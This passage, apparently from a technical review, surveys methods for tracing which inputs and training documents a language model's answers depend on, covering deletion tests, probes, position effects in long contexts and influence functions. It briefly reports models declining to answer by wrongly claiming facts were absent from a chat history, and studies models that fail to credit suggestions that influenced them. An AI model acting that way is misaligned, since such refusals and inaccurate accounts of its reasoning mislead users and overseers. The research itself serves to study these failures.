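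where l runs from 0 to L. Comprehensiveness measures whether the top pieces are necessary, so it should be high. Sufficiency measures how much of the probability is still missing when the model has only the top pieces, so it should be low. In the bridge example, where either A or B keeps the probability of "1931" at 0.9 and it is otherwise 0.03, three rankings give these results:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
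|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| A, C, D, B | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| C, D, A, B | 0.17 | 0.52 |

The ranking A, C, D, B gets the best possible score for sufficiency, because A alone is enough for the answer, and the worst possible score for comprehensiveness, because B still gives the answer when A is removed.

Zhou and Shah also searched directly for the rankings that do best on these two tests. On a sentiment classifier, the rankings they found scored 0.740 on comprehensiveness and 0.020 on sufficiency. The best standard method, LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on randomly changed inputs, scored 0.682 and 0.033. Zhou and Shah don't regard searching this way as cheating, since their rankings also did well on average on other tests and, they argue, anyone who trusts a metric has little reason not to optimize it. But they add that, for any given method, one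 can construct a test that it wins. A good result shows that a map predicts the effects of one kind of intervention, and whether that matters depends on what the reader wants to know.

### Holding the amount of text equal

The outcome also depends on how the text is removed. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods in deletion tests depends heavily on what replaces the missing input. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a similar problem with the amount of text that remains.

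They examined a "soft" test that keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets it to zero. Its sufficiency version measures how far the remaining tokens bring the output back from what the model produces on all-zero input. A map with higher scores overall keeps more tokens, so it can do better no matter which tokens it favors. Huang and Chan's correction raises every score s to a power α, which they choose separately for each map so that the average is a fixed target π:

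(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. Scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, for example, would keep 22% of the tokens on average. For a target of 40%, α is ½ and the scores become 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The order stays the same. The researchers repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

The table gives sufficiency results for Llama 3.1-8B on film reviews. Higher scores are better in both versions, but scores can't be compared between them. Value Zeroing scores a token by the effect of zeroing its representation, and Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own combination of gradients and attention.

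| Method | Tokens kept in original test | Original score | Score with equal retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores drop from second place to last, and the two worst methods become the two best. The original test had mostly measured how much text each method kept.

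The corrected results don't strongly support any method, though. Random scores still get over 90% of the best result, and most methods beat them only when at least half the text remains. No method is consistently best on sufficiency across datasets. When Huang and Chan removed high-scoring tokens instead of keeping them, Grad-ELLM had the best average in both models they tested, but they had used the same metric to choose its number of layers for each model and dataset. On one set of film-review sentences, random scores ranked first among nine methods in one of the models.

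### Passages from a known source

Even a fair deletion test can't detect a passage's contribution if the model already knows what the passage says. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by controlling what models had learned. Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, contains 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three passages come from documents used to fine-tune the models, and three from documents left out. For each question, a search found ten candidates of each kind, and GPT-4o selected the three most relevant of each. GPT-4o then smoothed the six shuffled passages into one continuous text.

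The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B before and after fine-tuning. They compared ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, which calculates Shapley-style scores for tokens from the model's hidden vectors. To judge the top k passages, they used the accuracy of the original model's answers:

utility = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with no context) / gain

removal impact = (accuracy with everything − accuracy without the top k) / gain

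where the gain is the accuracy with the full context minus the accuracy with none. As in the bridge example, some of the passages were redundant. In Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three passages recovered the whole gain, but removing them cost only 44% of it.

TracLLM had the best combination of the two measures in seven of nine settings. ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS) in all nine combinations of three models and three other datasets. Trinh and colleagues attribute such results to the match between method and metric, since ContextCite and the LDS both rely on random deletions. The different questions in the two tests could also explain part of the contrast.

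Next, they compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. Their consistency measure ranges from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to agreement at the top of the ranking. The scores were between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average, so the least consistent rankings were hardly better than chance.

Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model also knows the fact. That is debatable, since under the counterfactual definition of use, a passage should lose its score once the model can answer equally well without it. Scores fell after fine-tuning for the three methods that measure the probability of the response, while TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly. The result does establish that an attribution score depends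 on the particular model as well as the passage, so it can't be carried over to another version of that model.

In the final test, Trinh and colleagues checked whether the scores could be used to tell which passages the model had seen in training. They included only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the original model did not. They then converted the scores into labels. For example, if AttriBoT gave a passage more than an equal share of the total score, the passage was labeled as information from the context. Otherwise, it was labeled as knowledge stored in the model's weights. All the methods scored near 0.5, the rate expected from guessing, and the best reached 0.52.

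The fine-tuned model needed none of the six passages to answer these questions, so there was little reason to expect their scores to differ. The labels also record where each passage came from, not whether the model relied on it when answering. Still, the test shows that a low score is not a reliable sign of knowledge stored in the model's weights.

A low score for a passage that supports the answer is ambiguous. The model may not have used the passage, or it may have taken the same fact from another passage or from its training. Running the model without any passages shows whether it can answer from its training alone, but not whether it did so when the passages were present. Software that discards low-scoring passages could therefore remove evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

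Fine-tuning is also only a stand-in for pretraining. The researchers chose it because they could not inspect the public models' training data. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, whereas a fact may appear in many documents and wordings during pretraining. They recommend repeating the tests with other kinds of fine-tuning. A control model fine-tuned on unrelated text would also help, since fine-tuning might change the rankings even without teaching the model anything relevant.

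### Reading the source from hidden vectors

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, had much more success with probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's hidden vectors. To create examples, they checked whether a model could supply a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. The probes told the two cases apart with an F1 score of up to 0.96, while classifiers that saw only the passages scored at most 0.68.

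A probe might only detect whether the answer appears in the prompt. Brink and colleagues tested this with questions the model could answer from memory, adding to each an unrelated passage that contained the answer. A linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.541, close to chance. The linear probe therefore seems to rely partly, but not entirely, on this cue. This is uncertain, because the model may sometimes have copied the answer from the unrelated passage.

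When the model could answer from memory and a relevant passage also stated the answer, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the context. If that is right, models often take facts from the context that they could have recalled, and deleting the passage doesn't reveal this because the model then answers from memory. Nobody knows the true source in these cases, so the figure can't be checked directly.

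These results don't contradict Trinh and colleagues, because the probe assigns a source to a whole answer and doesn't identify which of six passages the model read.

### Information that is present but unused

Probes can also find information that a model fails to use. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, wrote prompts that assign a word to each of two keys, such as "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2. Filler text then repeats the wrong word several times before the prompt asks for the value of KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B usually got it wrong. When it chose the wrong word from about 50 candidates, a probe on its last layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's rate fell to 39%.

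With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model answered none of 400 prompts correctly. When Karim and colleagues repeated the right assignment every 128 tokens, it answered 399 correctly. This shows that the model can do the task over a short distance. It doesn't show that the model had kept the original assignment available, because each repetition supplies a fresh copy. They also designed controls that repeat a wrong or dummy assignment, but report results only for the right one.

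*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when facts change during a conversation. For example, a user first prefers visual learning and later switches to reading, but the model answers "visual" when asked for the latest preference. When the models made such errors, a probe gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama 3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it 3–6%.

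Guo and colleagues measured how Qwen's attention was split between old and current values in the prompt. The share on old values was 19 percentage points higher in wrong answers than in correct ones, after adjusting for prompt length. Redirecting attention to the current value corrected most of these errors in several model families, so attention to the old values was part of the cause. In these cases, an attention map could have pointed to the outdated statement behind a wrong answer.

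Larger models also lose track of changing facts. Given logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final state. These errors may have a different cause, though, because the models had to work out the current state from the log and may never have done so correctly.

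If a probe finds the right answer in a model's hidden vector when the model answers wrongly, that doesn't prove the output ignored the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. The right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the hidden vector contains it. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and gives answer 1 a score of −2 when 0 is right and −1 when 1 is right, so it always answers 0. When the right answer is 1, a probe can decode it from the hidden vector, but it can equally be read from the model's scores. The information raises the score of the right answer, though not enough to change the model's choice. The model therefore counts as using the information if the test measures probabilities, but not if it checks only the final answer.

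Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether information about the right answer disappears in the last step of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. On 193 errors the model made at the end of its training, a classifier trained on the hidden vector found the right answer 14% of the time, and one trained on the scores of the candidate answers found it 18% of the time. The sample is too small to rule out a difference, but the results show no sign that the information is lost.

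Models can also attend to text without using it. *Learning What Matters* (2026) divided the context into 32 blocks and found that the answer needed about 1.5 of them on average, but that 13 to 15 were needed to cover 90% of the attention from the answer's position. An estimate of how much context the answer needed would be far too high if it were calculated from those weights. In *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), models received routine requests that contained a false statement. Internal measurements suggested that the models had registered the error, and attention in late layers returned to the statement, but the models completed the task without correcting it.

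### What models say they relied on

Asking a model what it used takes less work than any of these methods. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, compared models' answers to that question with a removal test. In the main experiments, a user asks a question and suggests an answer, and the model must end its response with a line stating what it relied on. The researchers then ask the question four more times without the suggestion. If the model first gave the suggested answer but repeats it at most once, they count the suggestion as influential. If it repeats the answer at least three times, or didn't follow the suggestion in the first place, they count the suggestion as not influential. They exclude cases where the model repeats the answer exactly twice.

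Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often a model credits the suggestions that influenced it, and how often it correctly doesn't credit the others. Guessing gives 0.50, and eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Most of them credited few of the influential suggestions. Claude Opus 5.5 credited 10% and GPT-6.1-sol 17%. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

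Zhou and colleagues then trained open models on their own responses. Their method, CREDIT, rewrites only the final line of each response to match the result of the removal test. The table shows the effects of CREDIT and several alternatives on Qwen3-8B.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions not credited | Other suggestions wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
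| Told to name only what changed its answer | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
| Trained to admit influence in its reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

The model trained to admit influence in its reasoning reached 0.74 there, but the admission did not carry over to the final line. Across four open models, CREDIT raised balanced accuracy from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90.

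Those headline figures overstate what the models learned. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores 0.76–0.89 without any training, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. A fairer test uses only answers that match the suggestion, where the rule is useless because it gives the same result every time. On that test, CREDIT still raised Qwen3-8B's score substantially, from 0.49 to 0.77.

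The skill transferred only partly to other kinds of information. CREDIT's training data also included retrieved passages, tool results and answers from another AI. CREDIT improved reports about claims of expertise, which were not in the training data, but barely changed those about notes in the system prompt (0.62 to 0.63). Training on user suggestions alone lowered balanced accuracy on reports about tool results from 0.72 to 0.53.

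In another kind of self-report, the model edits the input so that its own answer would change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models succeed much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. A successful edit shows that the output depends on the edited words. But changing "great" to "terrible" in a film review would reverse almost any model's verdict, so larger models' success may reflect a better understanding of the task more than insight into their own computation.

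CREDIT's reports also have the same ambiguity as the removal test that supplied their labels. A model trained this way should report that it relied on nothing both when it ignored a suggestion and when the suggestion repeated information it already had.

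## How evenly models draw on long inputs

Attention maps of long prompts often show high scores at the beginning and end and low scores in the middle. This pattern could be an artifact, since attention sinks inflate the scores of early tokens, or the model may use the middle less. Researchers can investigate this without a map by placing the same fact at different positions in the prompt and recording how often the model answers a question about it correctly.

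### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a Wikipedia paragraph. Each prompt contained that paragraph and 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were related passages without the answer. If a model used all parts of its input equally well, its accuracy would not depend on where the answer was. The table shows accuracy in percent with 20 passages. The last two columns show accuracy with no passages and with only the answer paragraph.

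| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Answer passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was 32.2 percentage points higher when it was given only the passage containing the answer than when it was given no passages. When 19 distractor passages were added, the model kept 61% of that gain if the answer passage came first and 22% if it came last. With the answer passage in tenth place, it did slightly worse than with no passages. However, the prompt told models to use only the search results, so a model that missed the passage may not have given an answer it had learned in training.

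The U-shaped curve describes GPT-3.5-Turbo better than the other models. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct were affected more by the amount of other text than by the answer's position. Moving the passage containing the answer changed their accuracy by less than 5 points, while adding the 19 distractors lowered it by 16 to 30 points.

Liu and colleagues also checked several explanations. The position effect remained when they replaced the related distractors with random Wikipedia passages, though accuracy rose. It also remained when they shuffled the distractors and told the models the order was random. Another possible cause is the mask on later tokens, which prevents passages from attending to a question that comes after them. Putting the question both before and after the text made models almost perfect at looking up random codes in a list, but hardly changed the position effect for passages.

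The shape of the curve also varies with the model and its training. The smallest Llama 2 model favored only the end of the input, while the two larger ones favored both ends. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models mostly did best with text near the end, and that in long inputs they often did better with text in the middle than at the beginning. The drop in performance in the middle is not inherent to transformers, since *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) greatly reduced it by training Mistral-7B on questions that depend on short segments of long texts.

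### Context rot

By 2025, models did well on the standard needle-in-a-haystack test. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on harder versions at eight input lengths and with the needle in 11 positions. The needle's position made no notable difference, but accuracy fell as the input grew, even though only the amount of irrelevant text changed. The report calls this decline context rot.

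Accuracy fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question. A single distractor also lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best tip from a college professor. Models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, and the company could not explain why.

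In a more realistic test, models answered 306 questions, first from chat histories of about 113,000 tokens and then from extracts of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. Every model did better with the extracts. The gap was largest for the Claude models, mainly because they often declined to answer when given the full history. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat did not contain two dates when both were there.

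Position still mattered in one of Chroma's tasks, which required models to copy a long run of identical words with one odd word among them. Models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place if it came early. A model whose accuracy doesn't vary with position on a needle test may therefore still be affected by position on other tasks.

### Position effects across tasks

*MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from 2025 on several tasks, all using United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six languages. Scores were lowest in the middle of the document when models answered questions about details or wrote a missing paragraph, but most models did best there when they chose a missing sentence from a list of options.

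Li and colleagues warn against taking this peak as evidence that models understand the middle well. Sentences at the beginning and end of a report often introduce or summarize in a similar style, which makes them easy to confuse. Sentences in the middle tend to contain concrete facts, such as names and dates, that a model can match with the neighboring text. Average accuracy on this task was only 21%, compared with about 73% on questions about details, so the peak may mostly reflect how models guess.

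Liu and colleagues moved the same passage to different positions, while the UN benchmark compares different sentences in their original positions. The benchmark's curves therefore combine the effect of position with the effect of what reports usually contain at each position.

One of the benchmark's experiments does isolate a position effect by moving the instructions and answer options, which normally came after the document. Putting them at the beginning or in the middle raised accuracy for missing sentences near them and lowered it for those farther away. Part of what looks like a preference for the end of the input may therefore be a preference for text close to the question.

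### Long inputs in late 2026

Recent models are much better at finding things in long inputs. In MRCR, one of the harder retrieval tests, a long conversation contains several similar requests and the model has to retrieve a particular one, such as the third. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, September 2025) included a version of MRCR in a set of tests that it described as largely unsaturated. On the version with eight similar requests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens in March 2026 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% (*Long Context Benchmarks*, 2026).

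OpenAI's models have improved quickly at this. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% in March on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, reports 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for Astra. Astra scored 100% on inputs half as long. OpenAI lists no scores for Claude or Gemini models on this test. Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, thinks OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the continuing problems with long inputs.

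Averages this high leave little room for lower accuracy in the middle of the input, and an average of 100% leaves none. With an average of 96.3%, one tenth of the positions could still score as low as 63% if all the others were perfect, but a drop across half the input would have to be small. For retrieval, the strongest published results no longer show the mid-input drop that Liu and colleagues found in 2023.

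However, retrieving one item is easier than combining many. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on MRCR inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens but failed most of the questions about the operation logs described earlier, which required it to apply a series of changes in order.

High accuracy at every position in a long input doesn't imply an even attention map. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, and an answer that follows written reasoning may draw mainly on that reasoning rather than directly on the input.

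### Attention dilution and task scores

In *FOCUSFT*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model attend to more of its context and then measured whether it performed better. They use the term "attention dilution" for when attention sinks and favored positions draw attention away from relevant content. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning on long conversations makes this worse, because the model learns from examples in which it barely attends to the content.

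Their method, FocuSFT, adds a preliminary step to each training update:

1. Attach small temporary weights to about a third of the layers, and adjust them in two quick steps to predict the responses in the current example.
2. With the temporary weights in place, update the permanent weights in the usual way.
3. Discard the temporary weights.

During both kinds of update, tokens in the context can also attend to later tokens in the context, so the first token is no longer the only one that every position can attend to. After training, the model uses the ordinary causal mask.

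Pei and colleagues recorded attention during training on one conversation of 4,096 tokens and averaged it over all layers of Qwen2.5-7B. With ordinary fine-tuning, 13.5% of attention from the responses went to the prompts and tool results in the context, compared with 41.4% with FocuSFT. The share on the first five tokens fell from 30.1% to 0.06%. The remainder, presumably attention to the model's own responses, hardly changed, at about 56% with ordinary fine-tuning and 59% with FocuSFT.

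Almost all the attention the context gained therefore came from the sink. If one leaves the sink out and rescales the rest, as for any other map, the context's share roughly doubles, from 19.3% to 41.4%, instead of tripling.

Task scores did rise. The table shows percent accuracy on BABILong, a set of reasoning puzzles whose facts are scattered through long stories, for FocuSFT and for versions with only one of its two components.

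| Training | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.2 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Two-way attention in the context only | 65.4 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 33.0 |
| Temporary weights only | 82.4 | 72.6 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
| Both (FocuSFT) | 84.4 | 72.8 | 57.6 | 42.8 |

The gains were largest where the model had to connect several facts. At 4,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 51% to 77% on questions that need two facts. On questions that need only one, it rose from 78% to 84% at that length but fell from 57% to 52% at 16,000 tokens. Scores on a task that requires collecting words from the whole input rose from 72.9% to 81.1% at 16,000 tokens. Scores on realistic documents also rose, but by less.

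It is less clear that the extra attention caused these gains. The researchers credit two-way attention with removing the sink, the source of nearly all the extra attention. Yet two-way attention alone lowered the scores, and the temporary weights alone produced most of the improvement. The researchers compare attention shares only between ordinary fine-tuning and full FocuSFT. Shares for the two partial versions would show whether attention and accuracy rise together. The 41.4% also describes the model during training, when it uses a different mask than in the tests.

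Attention and accuracy follow the same pattern in Dream-7B, a diffusion model whose tokens can attend in both directions. In *Prefilling-dLLM*, Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026) found that it answered perfectly in inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, wherever the evidence was. In longer inputs, it did best when the evidence was close to the answer, and its attention also declined with distance. The beginning had no advantage. This fits the idea that ordinary models favor the beginning because they mask later tokens, although Dream also differs from them in other ways.

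### Ranking documents by attention

If position distorts a map in a regular way, an analyst might be able to estimate and remove the distortion. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two extended versions of Llama 2. An automated research system designed and ran the study and wrote the paper, which the human researchers reviewed.

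The correction builds on attention sorting, a 2023 method by Peysakhovich and Lerer. Attention sorting adds up the attention that the first token of the answer gives to each document, over all heads and layers, and then reorders the documents so that those with the most attention come last, where many models use information best. Repeating this several times improves the order. The correction estimates how much attention a typical irrelevant document gets at each position, subtracts that amount or divides by it, and then sorts once. The table gives accuracy in percent on inputs of about 28,000 tokens with about 166 documents, one of which contained the answer.

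| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One sort | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One sort with correction | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five sorts | 95.5 | 70.7 |

In the first model, raw attention needed no correction. A single sort moved the right document to an average position of 164.9, almost the end, which is better than one might expect from an average over all heads. In the second model, which strongly favors recent text, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five. That figure may be too high, because Tang and colleagues chose the correction's settings using the same questions they evaluated it on.

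The paper does not test why repeated sorting helps. One plausible reason is that relevance and position interact. A relevant document far from the end may get too little attention for any correction to separate it from the rest, but after one sort has moved it closer to the end, the model attends to it more strongly.

The ranking also depends on how the correction is made. Suppose the four bridge passages are part of a long report. Passage A, near the start, gets a weight of 0.003 where a typical passage gets 0.002. Passage D, near the end, gets 0.025 where a typical passage gets 0.020. D ranks first by raw weight and after subtracting the typical weight (0.005 to 0.001), but A ranks first after dividing by it (1.5 to 1.25). Moving A to the end and running the model again would be a better test than either correction.

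### Which parts reach a summary

A summary, unlike the answer to a typical question, is supposed to draw on the whole document. The direct way to measure its coverage is to list the facts in each part of the source and count how many appear in the summary. Common scores don't do this. Li and colleagues, for example, used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, so a low score doesn't show which section the model left out. They also found that some fluent summaries contained people, dates or institutions absent from the source, so a count has to exclude added facts.

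A count of covered facts still doesn't show where the model got them. In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) tested how much the words in a summary depended on the article, using BART, an older model, on news articles. For each word, they compared the model's prediction with those of two versions that saw only the summary so far. One was the same model without the article, and the other was a general version of BART with no training in summarization. On one dataset, about 70% of the words needed the article. For about 18%, both versions without the article made nearly the same prediction as the model that had it.

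One example is a summary about London's mayoral election. The article mentions "Mr Khan" and the summary contains "Sadiq Khan", so a direct count would treat the name as covered. But after "Sadiq", the general version gave "Khan" a probability of 0.99 without the article. After "David", it gave "Cameron" a probability of 0.01 without the article and 0.99 with it. Integrated gradients traced "Cameron" to the phrase "the prime minister warned", which a simple search for matching names would miss.

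Memorized articles can cause the same confusion on a larger scale. Xu and Durrett found about 4.5% of the test articles from their other dataset in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages used to train language models. A model trained on an article could state its facts without drawing much on the copy in the prompt.

They also gave the model one sentence of the article at a time. On the first dataset, at least one sentence alone gave the chosen word a probability of 0.96 or more in half of the predictions. On the other dataset, at least one sentence alone gave it a probability of 0.95 or more in three quarters of the predictions. In these cases, if the word also needs the article, a narrow map is correct because one sentence contains enough information. In the remaining cases, the model may have combined information from several sentences, and a map that highlights only one of them would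 be incomplete.

An analyst has to combine the maps for the whole summary before comparing them with coverage. Suppose a report has ten sections with one main fact each, and a five-sentence summary takes one fact from each of the first five sections, for a coverage of 5 out of 10. The map for each sentence has a breadth of 1, and the average of the five maps has a breadth of 5. If all five sentences came from the first section, the average would have a breadth of 1. The ContextCite counts for news summaries apply to single statements, so they don't measure the coverage of a whole summary.

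The two measures can also disagree for good reasons. If ten news articles report the same event and the summary mentions it once, a direct count shows that the summary covers the main fact of all ten. A map based on deleting one article at a time might give every article a score of zero, while an attention map might highlight only one. A section may also score highly on a map because it influenced the summary's tone, even though the summary includes none of its facts.

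### Narrow and broad maps

Suppose a map for the bridge question puts almost all the score on passage A. A good reader would use the input that way if nothing else in it bears on the answer. But if the input is a long report that also contains the sentence "Correction: the Tessamy Bridge opened in 1933, not 1931," the same map would be evidence that the model failed to use the correction.

Keeping only the highlighted passage doesn't separate these cases, because A alone leads to "1931" in both. The more informative test gives the model a short prompt with all the relevant passages and nothing else:

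| Input | No correction exists | Model misses the correction in a long input | Model can't use the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole report | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 |
| Passage A only | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 |
| All relevant passages only | 1931 | 1933 | 1931 |

If the answer changes to 1933 in the short prompt, the model can use the correction but failed to do so in the long one. Chroma's comparison of full chat histories with short extracts applies the same test to hundreds of questions. Moving the correction to the end of the full report helps identify the cause. If the model then answers 1933, position was a problem. If it still answers 1931, the report's length or its distractors are more likely explanations. If the answer is 1931 in every test, the results alone can't separate the first case from the third, so someone has to read the report and decide whether it contains evidence that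 should have changed the answer.

Broad maps need a similar check. A good answer to how many bridges in a report opened before 1940 has to depend on many passages, so a narrow map would be a warning sign. But if the question is when one bridge opened, a broad map may only reflect attention to text that made no difference. The analyst can test this by deleting all the low-scoring passages at once. If the probability of the answer barely changes, the answer didn't depend on them, but if it falls sharply, they matter together despite their low individual scores.

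## Tracing answers to training data

If a model answers "1889" to a question about the Eiffel Tower with no passages in the prompt, it learned the year from documents in its training data. Influence functions estimate how the answer would have changed if the developer had retrained the model without one of those documents. Computing this estimate requires only the finished model and the documents.

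### The influence formula

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over N documents, where a document's loss L is minus the log probability that the model gives its text. To study one document z, they give it a small extra weight ε, so that training would minimize

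average loss + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/N removes the document, and setting it to 1/N adds a second copy. The effect on an answer depends on three quantities:

1. The *training gradient* ∇L(z) is the direction and strength of the document's push on the parameters.
2. The *curvature* H, a table of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how firmly the training data as a whole holds the parameters in place. The parameters settle where push and resistance balance, at HΔθ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so they move by Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
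3. The *query gradient* ∇f is the rate at which f, the log probability of the answer, changes as the parameters move.

Together they give

influence of z on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

and the answer's log probability changes by about ε times this amount.

A model with one parameter, θ, shows how accurate the estimate is. Its four "documents" are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss on each is ½(θ − z)², so the best θ is their average, 3. The curvature is 1, and the training gradient of the document 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. Removing that document corresponds to ε = −¼, so the formula predicts that θ will change by −0.75. The average of the other three numbers is 2, so the true change is −1 and the estimate is 25% too small. With a thousand documents, the error would be 0.1%.

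The formula's assumptions do not hold for language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different sets of parameters may fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with a related matrix and add a small constant to its diagonal so that the result can always be inverted. The score then estimates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one document better or worse, while changing its other outputs and its parameters as little as possible, rather than the effect of retraining. Whether such scores also predict the results of actual retraining has to be tested separately.

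Redundancy is as much of a problem here as in deletion tests. Many web pages presumably give the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, and removing one would barely change the model's answer. The training gradient also shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the model already gives "1889" a probability of 0.99 in a training document, the gradient of that token's loss with respect to its logit has a size of only 0.01. Every page that states a well-learned fact can therefore have a score near zero, even though the model learned the fact from those pages together.

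### Gradient similarity, EK-FAC and TrackStar

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to avoid computing it.

The simplest method is gradient similarity, which scores a document by how closely its gradient matches the query's. It leaves out the curvature of the loss, which amounts to assuming that the curvature is the same in every direction in parameter space.

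EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues used, approximates the curvature. In a layer that multiplies an input vector by a weight matrix, the gradient from one token is the outer product of that input and the gradient at the layer's output. EK-FAC treats these two vectors as statistically independent, and layers as independent of each other. Each layer's curvature then splits into one table for its inputs and one for its output gradients. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a table of 10¹² entries with two tables of 10⁶ each. EK-FAC then re-estimates how strong the curvature is in each of the resulting directions. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the feed-forward blocks and treated attention as fixed, so they may have missed influence that works by changing where heads attend.

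TrackStar comes from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. It processes every gradient in four steps:

1. Divide each entry by its typical size, so that a few extreme parameters don't dominate.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.
3. Correct for curvature in this smaller space. The correction also suppresses directions that all the test questions share, because otherwise documents that merely resemble the question template rank highly.
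4. Rescale the vector to length 1.

A document's score is the dot product of its vector with the query's. Rescaling the vectors keeps documents with unusually large gradients from ranking near the top for every query, but it also means the score no longer reflects how strongly a document affects the model.

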